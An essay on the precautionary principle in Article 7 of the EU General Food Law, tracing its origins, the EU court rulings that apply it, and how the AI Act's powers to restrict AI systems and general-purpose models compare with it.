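# The precautionary principle in EU food law as a template for AI regulation

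## What Article 7 says and where it came from

Article 7 of the EU's General Food Law lets public authorities temporarily restrict a food when they have found that it might harm health but it is still scientifically uncertain whether it does, or how badly. The article defines the precautionary principle for EU food law. Under this principle, authorities may act against a possible serious harm without waiting for proof. The General Food Law is the common name for the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), which sets general principles for food legislation across the EU and created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the agency that assesses food risks.

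The precautionary principle extends well beyond food. It entered the EU Treaties, which name it without defining it, through environmental policy. Writers on artificial intelligence now invoke it because AI regulators also have to decide about harms that nobody can yet measure well. Most cite the general principle rather than Article 7, but the article matters to their argument because in it lawmakers turned a broad idea into conditions that an authority can meet or fail to meet.

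### BSE and the separation of science from politics

In March 1996 the British government announced that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, was the most likely cause of a new fatal disease in people. Scientists could not yet tell how many people would fall ill, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, banned exports of British beef, and the Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998. Other scares followed, including dioxin in animal feed. According to a 2018 paper circulated by the Council of the European Union, the food crises of those years endangered public health, cost huge sums in market support and lost trade, and badly damaged trust in the EU's food rules. The Commission responded with a White Paper on Food Safety in January 2000, which led to the General Food Law.

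The law assigns risk assessment to scientists and risk management to politicians. Risk assessment has four steps. Assessors first identify a hazard, meaning an agent in food that could cause harm. They then characterise it by working out how severe the harm is and, where they can, how it varies with the dose. Next, they estimate how much of the agent people take in. Finally, they use these findings to judge how likely and how serious the harm is in the population. EFSA does this work at EU level. The Commission and the member states manage the risk, which means weighing the options and choosing what to do, if anything.

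Members of the European Parliament wanted the new agency to be able to address recommendations to risk managers and advise them on options. The Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments sit, refused. It argued in its *Common Position (EC) No 2/2002* (2002) that such advice would breach the separation of risk assessment from risk management, one of the regulation's basic principles.

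Article 6 of the General Food Law requires food law to be based on risk analysis, except where that does not suit the circumstances or the measure. Risk assessors must use the available scientific evidence and work independently, objectively and transparently. Risk managers must then take account of the assessors' results, other legitimate factors and, where the conditions in Article 7(1) are relevant, the precautionary principle. Risk managers, not EFSA's scientists, therefore apply precaution in this sense.

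### The article clause by clause

Suppose a study in rats links a plant extract sold in food supplements to liver damage. Nobody knows whether human livers react the same way, or how much of the extract people consume.

Article 7(1) requires an authority to assess the available information before it uses the article to restrict the extract. The assessment can be incomplete, because it covers only the information available. But an authority that skips the assessment and acts on a newspaper story cannot rely on Article 7.

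The assessment must identify "the possibility of harmful effects on health". The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000) had instead required that "a risk to health is identified". The regulation defines risk as a function of the probability and severity of an adverse health effect. Read strictly, the proposal therefore required authorities to know something about probability, and in the hard cases they don't. Days after the Commission submitted its draft, the Council of the European Union adopted a resolution on the precautionary principle that referred to the possibility of harmful effects. EU leaders annexed the resolution to the European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* at their Nice summit in December 2000. In September 2001 the Council rewrote Article 7 to match, and gave consistency with the resolution as its reason.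 Recital 21 in the preamble still refers to circumstances in which a risk "exists".

The rat study would probably be enough to show a possibility of harm, but a complaint that plant extracts in general are poorly tested would probably not. The article does not define the difference between a possibility and a guess, so the courts have had to.

Scientific uncertainty must also remain after the assessment. If new studies show that the extract is safe, or establish the dose at which it injures people, ordinary risk management applies instead of Article 7.

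Where these conditions hold, authorities "may" act, but Article 7 does not require them to. A measure must be necessary for the high level of health protection "chosen in the Community" (the EU's legal forerunner), and that level is a political choice about how much risk consumers should bear. The measure is also provisional and applies while authorities await the scientific information needed for a more comprehensive risk assessment.

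Under paragraph 2, the measure must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than the chosen level of protection requires. If a maximum dose would protect consumers just as well, a ban on the extract goes too far. Authorities must also consider technical and economic feasibility and other legitimate factors, such as the societal, economic, traditional, ethical and environmental ones named in recital 19. They must review the measure within a reasonable period. The article sets no fixed deadline, because the period depends on the nature of the risk and the type of information needed to clear up the uncertainty. Waiting for a long human study should therefore justify a later review than reanalysing existing data would.

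Article 7 names no authority and creates no procedure. Under Article 4, it is part of a general framework that authorities must follow when they take measures. The power to ban or restrict a product usually comes from another provision or from national law, and Article 7 sets the conditions for using it. Some later food laws refer to it expressly. For example, Article 5 of Regulation (EU) No 609/2013, which covers food for infants, patients and people on weight-loss diets, applies the precautionary principle as Article 7 sets it out. Lawmakers added rules on risk communication to Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 in 2019, but the May 2021 consolidated version keeps the original wording of Article 7. Great Britain kept the article after Brexit, with "Great Britain" in place of "the Community".

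### The 2000 Communication

Much of the thinking behind Article 7 is in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000 Communication), published on 2 February 2000, about ten months before the draft regulation. The Council had asked for guidelines in 1999. The document is guidance that does not change any legislation, and it covers the environment as well as human, animal and plant health.

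The European Commission separated the decision whether to act from the decision how to act. Whether to act is "eminently political" because it depends on the level of risk that a society will accept, and doing nothing can be a proper answer. A scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, should come first, but decision-makers should not use missing proof of cause and effect, or a missing estimate of probability, as an excuse for inaction. An authority can act by funding research or warning the public, as well as by imposing a ban.

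The Commission distinguished the precautionary principle from the caution that scientists build into their own work. As part of risk assessment, toxicologists apply a safety factor when they derive an acceptable daily intake for humans from animal studies, and they make it larger when the data are poor. The precautionary principle applies when the data are too limited even for such techniques.

For the decision how to act, the Commission set out criteria:

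- Measures should be proportional to the chosen level of protection and should not aim at zero risk, although a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.
- Authorities should treat comparable situations alike and should not discriminate arbitrarily by geographical origin.
- Measures should be consistent in scope and nature with those already in force in equivalent areas where the data are complete.
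- Authorities should examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, over the short and the long term. An economic analysis belongs in this where it is feasible, but health carries more weight than economic considerations.
- They should review measures as the science develops.
- They may assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence, for instance to the manufacturer.

The Commission also said that decision-makers should take due account of advice supported by only a minority of scientists, provided that the minority's credibility and reputation are recognised. It did not explain who must recognise them, which leaves a good deal of room for interpretation in any field where experts dispute each other's standing. Article 7 does not mention minority views, though Article 28 of the General Food Law requires EFSA's scientific panels to record them.

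The Commission also tied "provisional" to the state of knowledge rather than to a date. A measure stays in force as long as the data remain incomplete, imprecise or inconclusive and the risk is still too high to impose on society. That rule alone would let a provisional ban last for ever if nobody did the research. As a safeguard, the Commission said that research must continue and that tight budgets and political priorities do not excuse excessive delay.

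### What the article kept and what it left out

Both texts also had to fit world trade law. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement) governs the rules that countries adopt to protect people, animals and plants from unsafe food, pests and disease, and normally requires scientific evidence for them. Article 5.7 makes an exception. In a dispute over Japanese rules on agricultural products, the WTO's Appellate Body read four requirements into it and held that a country must meet all of them. The scientific information must be insufficient, and the country must act on the pertinent information that is available. To keep the measure, the country must seek the additional information needed for a more objective risk assessment and review the measure within a reasonable period.

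| | 2000 Communication | Article 7 | SPS Article 5.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Environment; human, animal and plant health | Health | Human, animal and plant life or health |
| Trigger | Potentially dangerous effects, with too much uncertainty to determine the risk | Possible harm to health, with persisting uncertainty | Insufficient scientific evidence |
| Duration | Until knowledge improves, with regular review | Provisional, with review in a reasonable period | Provisional, with review in a reasonable period |
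| Missing evidence | Authorities may assign the task, case by case | No rule | The country taking the measure must seek it |
| Non-discrimination and consistency | Both named | Neither named | Neither named |
| Costs and benefits | Examination of action and inaction | Feasibility and other legitimate factors | Not named |

Article 7 kept the core of the 2000 Communication, which calls for an evaluation, then a provisional measure proportionate to a politically chosen level of protection, and then a review. The article refers only to health and leaves out the environment, where the principle began.

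The omission of non-discrimination and consistency probably matters least. The Commission had presented its criteria as principles for all risk management, so they still applied to authorities even though Article 7 left them out. Recital 8 also commits the EU to applying its level of health protection without discrimination. Omitting the cost-benefit examination is a more substantial change, because an authority can assess whether a measure is feasible without comparing society's gains and losses from acting with those from waiting.

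The largest gap is that a provisional measure under Article 7 depends on new information, but the article does not require anyone to produce it. The SPS Agreement places that duty on the country that imposes the measure. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, summarises the 2000 Communication in *The precautionary principle*. According to that summary, consumers and their associations must usually demonstrate a danger, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. A precautionary measure may shift that burden to the producer, but only after a case-by-case examination.

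Reading the whole 2000 Communication into Article 7 to fill these gaps would be a mistake. *The Impact of the Definition of the Precautionary Principle*, in the *Common Market Law Review*, points out that older policy statements and court rulings may differ in some respects from the enacted definition, and that other provisions of the General Food Law narrow the principle's scope.

Lawmakers also wanted to protect trade within the Community, because member states had been invoking precaution to keep out one another's food. Recital 20 notes the resulting barriers to free movement and calls for a uniform basis for using the principle throughout the Community. In its blunter draft, the European Commission expected a uniform basis to reduce "improper use" of the principle and objected to food safety measures based on "general conjecture". Neither phrase is in the final text, but the conditions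 in Article 7 still guard against both problems, since they bind a national ministry that wants to block an import as much as they help one that wants to protect its consumers.

### Prevention, authorisation and emergencies

Article 7 is easy to confuse with other parts of food law that also keep products from consumers, such as ordinary prevention. If inspectors find salmonella in a batch of chicken, they know the hazard and what it does to people. Article 14 of the General Food Law forbids the sale of unsafe food, so the authority doesn't need to rely on precaution or call its measure provisional.

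Under pre-market authorisation, a company may not sell a new food additive or a novel food until the EU has approved it. Novel foods are broadly those that people in the EU did not eat to any significant degree before May 1997. The European Commission called prior approval of medicines, pesticides and additives "one way of applying the precautionary principle", because the legislator treats the whole class as hazardous until companies have done the scientific work to show otherwise. Under Article 7, by contrast, the plant extract is lawfully on sale and stays there until an authority can point to a possible harm from it. The authorisation requirement is also permanent, whereas a measure under Article 7 must be justified again at each review. People who want developers to prove a product safe before release are asking for authorisation, which Article 7 does not provide.

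The emergency powers in Articles 53 and 54 of the General Food Law have a higher threshold than Article 7 and tighter time limits. Article 53 applies when a food or feed is clearly likely to pose a serious risk to people, animals or the environment, and the member states concerned cannot contain it adequately. The Commission must then act immediately, for example by suspending sales or imports or by imposing special conditions. It can act before the usual vote of the member states' representatives, but that procedure must confirm, amend, revoke or extend the measure within ten working days. If a member state has officially asked for emergency measures and the Commission has not acted, Article 54 allows that state to take its own protective measures until the EU adopts common ones. Under Article 7, a possibility of harm is enough, action is optional, and the time for review depends on the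 science.

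## How the EU courts have applied the conditions

The EU courts have settled some of the questions that Article 7 leaves open, though rarely in cases about Article 7 itself. Most of the leading judgments apply the general precautionary principle because the measure either predated the General Food Law or was based on other legislation, such as the EU's pesticide rules.

### How much evidence an authority needs

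The earliest of these judgments concern the Commission's 1996 worldwide ban on exports of British cattle and beef. The British warning about BSE was based on ten unusual cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in people, with no direct evidence linking them to BSE. In Case C-180/96, the United Kingdom argued that the Commission had wanted to calm the beef market rather than protect health. The National Farmers' Union challenged the ban in the English courts, which referred the question to the Court of Justice as Case C-157/96.

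On 5 May 1998 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled against both. It held that the institutions may act when the existence or size of a health risk is uncertain, without waiting for the risk to become fully apparent. The Court did not call this the precautionary principle, and it drew support from the Treaty's provisions on the environment. Later courts cite the two judgments as early applications of the general principle.

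Neither judgment set a minimum level of evidence. The Court of First Instance (now the General Court, whose judgments can be appealed to the Court of Justice) set one in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002). Farmers were adding small amounts of the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. Doctors feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and to related antibiotics that hospitals need, then spread to people. Nobody had proved that this happened, but according to Times Higher Education, the World Health Organization and other bodies had recommended in 1997 and 1998 that farmers end the practice immediately or gradually. In December 1998 the Council withdrew authorisation for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed, and Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

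The Court applied the general principle because the Council had acted three years before the General Food Law existed. It held that an authority may act without conclusive evidence that the risk is real or that the harm would be serious. But the authority may not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", and the data available at the time must adequately support its concern. It also may not aim at zero risk, because nobody can prove that an antibiotic in feed will never do harm.

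Pfizer lost, even though the EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. The Court allowed the Council to depart from that conclusion if it gave reasons of a scientific level comparable to the committee's. It reasoned that scientific advisers have no democratic mandate to decide how much risk the public should bear. On the same day, in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court upheld the ban on another of the four antibiotics, although the institutions had not asked the committee for an opinion on withdrawing it. The Court held that they could act without such an opinion only in exceptional cases and with other adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity.

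The judges left it to the EU institutions to assess whether virginiamycin was dangerous. When an institution makes a complex scientific or political assessment, the courts annul the result only if the institution made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion. To prove a manifest error, a company has to show that the institution's reading of the facts was implausible, and one respectable study contradicting that reading is rarely enough. The courts are stricter about procedure. They expect an institution to examine all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially and to explain its decision.

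### A ban no wider than its assessment

Queisser Pharma, a German company, wanted to sell a food supplement containing L-histidine, an amino acid that people eat every day in ordinary food. As EU Law Radar explains in *Case C-282/15, Queisser Pharma*, German law generally banned food supplements containing any amino acid unless the company obtained a temporary licence. A licence lasted up to three years and a company could renew it only three times, according to NutraIngredients' trade news report *ECJ strikes down German amino acid restrictions* (2017). Queisser applied for a licence in 2006, while arguing that it didn't need one because L-histidine was harmless. The authorities refused the application in 2012.

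In *Queisser Pharma*, the Court of Justice interpreted Articles 6 and 7 of the General Food Law. It held that an authority must first identify the possible harmful effects of a substance, then assess the risk comprehensively using the most reliable data and the latest international research. The authority may then restrict the substance if the existence or extent of the risk is still uncertain and real harm is likely should the risk materialise.

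The word "comprehensively" fits awkwardly with the wording of Article 7, but the two are compatible if the first assessment must cover all the available evidence without having to settle the question.

Germany's ban covered every amino acid. Articles 6 and 7 ruled it out if the risk analysis behind it covered only some of them, which the Court left for the German court to check. The time limit on licences was unlawful in any event, because it applied even to substances whose safety was established. Restrictions under Article 7 must be provisional, but Germany's ban was permanent and only the licences expired.

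### Products that the EU has already approved

In 1998 the EU authorised MON 810, a maize genetically modified to resist insects. In 2013 Italy asked the Commission to take emergency measures against it, citing new Italian studies. EFSA found nothing in the studies to undermine its earlier conclusions about the maize's safety, but Italy banned cultivation by decree anyway. Giorgio Fidenato and other farmers planted MON 810 in 2014, and Italian prosecutors brought criminal charges against them.

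EU law on genetically modified food allows emergency measures against an authorised product only where it is evident that the product is likely to pose a serious risk to health or the environment. The Italian court asked whether Article 7 let Italy act on weaker evidence. In *Case C-111/16* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it did not. Article 7 states a general principle for all food, including food that nobody has fully assessed. MON 810 had passed a full scientific assessment before it went on sale, so the stricter and more specific rule applied. Advocate General Bobek had given the Court the same advice (*Opinion of Advocate General Bobek*, 2017). He considered the emergency rule a concrete version of the precautionary principle, in which the legislature had already decided how much evidence urgent action requires.

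Corcione (2018), in *Emergency Measures Against GMOs Between Harmonizing and De-harmonizing Trends*, reads the judgment as confirming the Court's strict interpretation of the conditions for such measures. GAVC Law's *Now you see me, now you don't* (2017) explains the result by pre-emption, meaning that once EU legislation regulates a subject in detail, member states lose much of their freedom to act alone. A government that thinks the EU has underestimated a danger therefore has less freedom to use Article 7 once the EU has approved the product. New and reliable evidence of a serious risk would still justify a ban. Since 2015, a separate directive has also let member states ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops for reasons other than safety, such as land use or agricultural policy.

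### The costs of acting and of waiting

Article 7 omits the examination of costs and benefits, but this may make little difference, at least for the Commission. In 2013, after losses of bee colonies, the Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides and, in a separate regulation, a fourth insecticide, fipronil. The manufacturers sued. On 17 May 2018 the General Court upheld the neonicotinoid restrictions but annulled most of those on fipronil.

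In *BASF Agro* (Case T-584/13), the General Court struck down restrictions on fipronil because the Commission had not assessed their impact beforehand, not because of the science. The court's press release, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), explains this omission. The Commission's own 2000 Communication calls for such an assessment, and the court held that skipping it breached the precautionary principle, which is usually used to defend restrictions.

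The duty to examine likely effects is light. In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the neonicotinoid case, the General Court accepted a fairly brief examination. The Commission had to acquaint itself with the likely positive and negative effects, economic and otherwise, but could choose the form and depth of the analysis. The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in 2021.

Both judgments apply the general principle under the pesticide legislation, so they do not settle what Article 7 requires. The Commission would still find it hard to argue that its own guidelines, the 2000 Communication, bind it for pesticides but not for food. The guidelines do not bind a national ministry acting under Article 7 in the same way, because the ministry did not write them. A company challenging the ministry's measure would have to argue instead that the measure is disproportionate.

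### Relaxing a measure when knowledge changes

Governments can also use precaution to argue against ever loosening a rule, as France did over a group of brain diseases in sheep and goats that includes scrapie and is related to BSE. EU rules had required farmers to destroy many of the animals in a flock once one of them tested positive. In 2007 and 2008 the Commission relaxed the rules to allow meat from such flocks to be sold to consumers if the slaughtered animals passed a rapid test. France challenged the changes in court, arguing that the tests could miss infected animals, and the President of the General Court suspended the changes while the case was pending.

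The General Court dismissed the action in 2011 (Case T-257/07), and the Court of Justice dismissed France's appeal in 2013 (Case C-601/11 P). Both applied the general principle together with the specific legislation on these diseases. When new information changes the perception of a risk, or shows that milder measures can contain it, the institutions must adapt the rules, and they keep their discretion over the level of risk they will accept. France had not shown a manifest error, so the courts upheld the relaxed rules, giving the decision to lift restrictions the same deference that the antibiotics ban had received.

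### Red yeast rice and the four-year deadline

Courts decide whether a review took place within a "reasonable period" only when somebody sues. Article 8 of Regulation (EC) No 1925/2006, which covers vitamins and other substances that companies add to food, sets the period in advance. If the authorities identify a harmful effect, the Commission can ban the substance by listing it in Part A of an annex, or restrict it by listing it in Part B. If they identify only the possibility of harm and scientific uncertainty persists, the Commission lists the substance in Part C, which places it "under scrutiny". The test for Part C is almost word for word the same as the test in Article 7.

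Red yeast rice shows how the list works. Manufacturers sell this fermented rice in supplements for lowering cholesterol. Its active substances are monacolins. One of them, monacolin K, has the same chemical structure as the prescription drug lovastatin, as the Lithuanian news site Lrytas noted in *ES balsavo už raudonųjų mielių ryžių draudimą maisto papilduose* (2026). In 2018 EFSA described several uncertainties but concluded that as little as 3 mg a day could lead to severe liver damage and muscle damage, including rhabdomyolysis, in which muscle cells break down.

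*Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/860* (2022) responded by limiting supplements, under Part B, to less than 3 mg of monacolins per recommended daily portion. Labels had to warn against use by pregnant women, people under 18 or over 70 and anyone taking cholesterol-lowering medication, among others. The regulation also placed the use of monacolins in supplements under scrutiny, under Part C. *Europe*, a summary by the compliance firm FoodChain ID, adds that the industry had 18 months to send EFSA data showing that monacolins were safe. The European Commission then had to decide within four years whether to allow the substance generally, restrict it or ban it. The regulation took effect on 22 June 2022, so the decision was due by 22 June 2026.

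Listing in Part C, which has no equivalent in Article 7, does not take a product off the market, so supplements below 3 mg stayed on sale throughout. Companies had to decide whether to pay for the missing research. They did not have to submit data, but they clearly risked a ban if they submitted none.

Four interested parties submitted files, including clinical studies and reports of side effects. In January 2025 EFSA concluded that the data did not establish that monacolins are safe below 3 mg a day, and that it could not identify any daily intake that raised no safety concerns. The European Commission's services then drafted a complete ban, *Commission Regulation (EU) …/… as regards monacolins from red yeast rice*. According to Lrytas, the member states' representatives voted on 13 May 2026 for a ban.

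The deadline passed without a final regulation. Europalov's *Berikingsforordningen*, an entry in a Norwegian database of EU legislation, records that the Commission sent the draft to the European Parliament and the Council for scrutiny and published it on 10 July. NutraIngredients' *Study suggests multi-component blend as monacolin alternative amid impending EU ban* (2026) still described the ban as impending in late August. Article 8 specifies no consequence for missing the deadline, and the 2022 limits stay in force until the Commission replaces them. The draft gives products already on the market another 12 months. Lrytas expected the final regulation to be published in autumn 2026, which would allow those products to stay on sale until autumn 2027, nine years after EFSA's first warning.

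The draft's reason for the ban is that companies could not establish safety, although EFSA repeated its concern about severe effects at 3 mg. That reasoning is more open to challenge because of a dispute over hydroxyanthracene derivatives, plant substances found in aloe, senna and rhubarb root, some of which act as laxatives. In 2021 the Commission banned several of these substances under Part A, along with aloe leaf preparations containing them, and placed senna and rhubarb preparations under scrutiny. In November 2024 the General Court annulled bans on preparations containing these substances.

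Article 8 already reserved immediate bans for cases with an identified harmful effect and sent uncertain cases to Part C. The 2024 judgments therefore seem to have enforced the existing threshold, not raised it. The Commission cannot use precaution to treat an uncertain harm as an established one, but it can still put the substance under scrutiny. For monacolins, it is using its separate power to make the decision that closes the four-year period. A manufacturer could still argue that a ban on doses below 3 mg needs evidence of harm at those doses, and the courts did not address that argument in the judgments discussed here. Nicolle reported in *Botanical safety* (October 2026) that the use of Article 8 procedures in recent years had been controversial.

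The four-year period for senna and rhubarb ended in April 2025. The Commission still had only a draft regulation in July 2026, when it sent the Council of the European Union *Commission Regulation (EU) .../... as regards certain botanical species containing hydroxyanthracene derivatives* (2026).

### Light review and long provisional measures

These cases establish that an authority needs some scientific support for its concern, though not proof. Its ban must match what it assessed, and it must adapt the ban when knowledge changes. The Commission must also consider the consequences of acting and of not acting. The German and Italian national measures both failed these tests. The courts upheld most EU measures, except the fipronil measure and the aloe ban.

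Legal scholars have long objected that the courts review EU measures too lightly. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* treats the principle as an inner limit on the institutions' broad discretion. That limit constrains them little if judges step in only when an error is manifest. Light review affects people who want more protection as much as companies that want less. In *Blaise* (Case C-616/17, 2019), the subject of *Fact or Fiction*, French activists on trial for damaging containers of weedkiller argued that the EU's approval system for pesticides was not precautionary enough. The Court of Justice looked for a manifest error by the legislature and found none.

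Judges have been more willing to intervene where legislation gives them a definite standard. In 2007 the Court of First Instance annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat in a case brought by Sweden. One study had found a worker's exposure above the acceptable level, so the judges could compare a measurement with a limit without redoing the toxicology. In other cases some deference is hard to avoid, since judges can't test the science themselves and have no mandate to choose a society's level of risk. But with deference, the quality of a precautionary decision depends largely on the institution that makes it.

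Critics also point out that provisional measures can last for years. The EU lifted the last of the 1996 restrictions specific to British beef only in 2006. In 2003 it provisionally banned five growth hormones for cattle while it sought more complete scientific information, and the ban is still in force more than twenty years later. Length alone does not prove abuse, because a danger can stay uncertain for a long time. The beef restrictions ended as the epidemic receded and controls improved. The hormone ban is harder to defend as provisional, because the authority that benefits from keeping it must also look for the evidence that might end it. No court in the cases discussed here annulled a restriction because it had stayed provisional for too long.

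## How EU AI law compares with Article 7

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, sets safety requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, and puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Act also lets authorities restrict AI or take it off the market, but most of these powers depend on a breach of the rules or a finding that a risk exists, whereas Article 7 of the General Food Law requires only a possible harm.

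### Where precaution appears in the AI Act

None of the articles that govern these restrictions (Articles 79, 82, 90, 92 and 93 of the AI Act) names the precautionary principle, but legal scholars see its influence in the Act's overall design. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, for instance, describes the Act's approach as an attempt to reconcile the principle with proportionality. The bans in Article 5 of the Act fit that description best. For example, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and no authority has to show that a particular system would do harm. However, the legislature imposed that ban once, for a whole class of products, whereas authorities apply Article 7 case by case.

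Article 7 of the AI Act (unrelated to Article 7 of the General Food Law) also lets the Commission add new uses to the high-risk list. Gulotta (2026), in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, sees precautionary thinking in the aim of updating the Act, with scientific advice, before new technology violates people's rights. But the Commission must first show that a new use poses a risk at least as great as the uses already listed, and listing a use only subjects it to safety requirements.

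The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which covers some consumer products, does name the precautionary principle and requires authorities to take due account of it. As Gulotta points out, the regulation acts as a safety net for AI systems that are not high-risk.

A court could also apply the general precautionary principle to the AI Act even if the Act does not state it. The Court of Justice used precautionary reasoning to uphold the 1996 beef ban without naming the principle. It is less clear how judges would treat possible harm to privacy or free expression, since the cases on food, feed and pesticides concerned health and the environment.

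### A definition of risk without a method

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The General Food Law defines risk in almost the same way, but its Article 7 also covers cases in which nobody can yet estimate the probability or the severity. The AI Act includes powers to restrict AI but has no equivalent rule for using them in such cases.

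This matters because the estimates are often missing. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), Gasiola, Cen and Zufall found that the Commission gave no specific method for calculating risk in either its 2021 impact assessment or its later guidelines. Even the meaning of "probability" depends on which event an assessor counts. If one chatbot conversation in a million causes harm, the probability of harm is tiny for any single conversation, but some harm is almost certain over ten million conversations a year.

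Rare harms are even harder to estimate. Nobody can measure how often people use an AI system to create a biological weapon if it has never happened. Some statisticians would assign such an event a probability of zero, while others would start from a prior estimate and arrive at a number above zero. Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies could exploit this freedom to choose a method, a practice they call "risk hacking". A provider that collects little data will observe few harms and can then report a low risk.

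Assessors must also decide how to combine the two quantities. The simplest method is expected risk, which multiplies the probability P of each harmful event E by its severity s and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Suppose a catastrophe has a severity of one million and a probability of one in ten million, while a nuisance has a severity of one and a probability of one half. Multiplying the two gives the catastrophe a score of 0.1 and the nuisance 0.5, so a regulator who relied on this score alone would give the nuisance priority. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies a different approach, in which assessors consider severity before probability. For example, the Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places because of how severely it interferes with rights, not because of how often it goes wrong.

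Their reading would bring the Act closer to Article 7, because a regulator could treat a grave harm as important before anyone knew how likely it was. But this reading concerns how the Act classifies AI systems, and it would not give authorities any new power to restrict them.

### The Code of Practice

The precautionary principle appears by name in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Providers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter's duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, reproduces the text on its website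 as *Safety & Security Chapter*.

In a recital, the signatories recognise the precautionary principle's important role where scientific data do "not yet permit a complete assessment" of a systemic risk. This condition is close to the Commission's account of when authorities may take precautionary measures. The practical consequence is only that signatories should consider how quickly people are adopting the models and where research and development are heading when they identify systemic risks.

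The recital therefore guides companies but gives the regulator no power. It also places precaution in risk assessment rather than risk management. In the terms of the 2000 Communication, this makes it closer to a toxicologist's safety factor than to Article 7.

Another recital arguably goes further without mentioning precaution. It recognises that signatories will often have to use at least state-of-the-art safety measures unless they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with something less advanced, so doubt counts against the company. But if a signatory is unsure how to read the appendix on systemic risks, the code refers it back to probability and severity, which are unknown in the hardest cases.

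### Powers over AI systems

The AI Act distinguishes models from AI systems, such as chatbots or programs that rank job applicants. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, supervise most systems. Article 79 requires an authority to evaluate a system if the authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The definition of such a system comes from general product law and is based on a product's potential to cause unacceptable harm. An authority may therefore need little more evidence to start an evaluation than it would need to act under Article 7.

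Before restricting an AI system, the authority must evaluate whether it complies with the AI Act. If it does not, the authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days. If the operator fails to take adequate action, the authority must take "provisional measures" to restrict the system, ban it or remove it from the market.

A national measure under the AI Act is provisional because the Commission and the other member states can still object to it, whereas a measure under Article 7 is provisional because the science is incomplete. If nobody objects within three months, or within 30 days if the AI system breaks one of the Act's bans, the measure counts as justified, even if no new evidence has arrived.

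An authority can also find that a high-risk system is dangerous even though it follows all the rules. In that case, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 82*, the authority must require the operator to remove the risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The Commission then decides whether the national measure is justified.

Like Article 7, this power does not require a breach. But the authority must find that the system "presents a risk", and the provision granting the power does not specify how certain the authority must be. If "risk" has its Article 3(2) meaning, one worrying but inconclusive study might not be enough. The finding would be easier to make under the product-law definition, which emphasises potential harm.

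Article 82 of the AI Act also gives national authorities more freedom than Italy had over MON 810 maize. The difference is reasonable because the maize had already passed a full scientific assessment, whereas Gulotta notes that the AI Act generally makes companies responsible for checking their own products.

### Powers over general-purpose models

Suppose outside researchers report that a widely used model might help a novice make a biological weapon. Results from other tests conflict with this finding, and the provider has met all its obligations.

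The AI Act's scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The panel may alert the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. *Article 90*, in the Commission's edition, allows an alert when the panel has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk.

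The panel needs only a suspicion to issue an alert, but an alert only allows the Commission to use its powers to assess the matter. At least a simple majority of the panel must also support the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an unofficial copy of the panel's rules. A minority of the experts therefore cannot issue one, although the 2000 Communication asked decision-makers to take account of credible minority advice.

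The next step would be an evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for one. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information already gathered is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model classed as having systemic risks to investigate those risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The second ground requires no suspected breach, so the AI Office could evaluate the model in the example. It has had this power since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page.

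Article 93 of the AI Act then lets the Commission request measures "where necessary and appropriate". The European Commission's *Article 93* page shows that the conditions vary with the measure:

- The Commission may ask a provider to take steps to comply with its obligations.
- It may ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".
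- It may ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, with no further condition.

A provider that ignores a request risks a fine.

The threshold for reducing a risk is similar to the one in *Pfizer*, where the authority needed adequate supporting data but not proof. Strangely, the article sets no such threshold for a recall, which is far more drastic. Read literally, it would let the Commission request a recall without a breach or an evaluation. Article 7 is stricter because it requires an assessment of the available information.

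A narrower reading is more plausible. A recital to the AI Act presents these requests as ways to enforce the provider's obligations (Springlex, 2024). The EU's general requirement of proportionality also makes it hard to justify a recall on weaker evidence than a safety fix would require. In the example, the Commission would be wise to evaluate the model first and request its withdrawal only if milder measures could not address the concern.

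### Interim measures since August 2026

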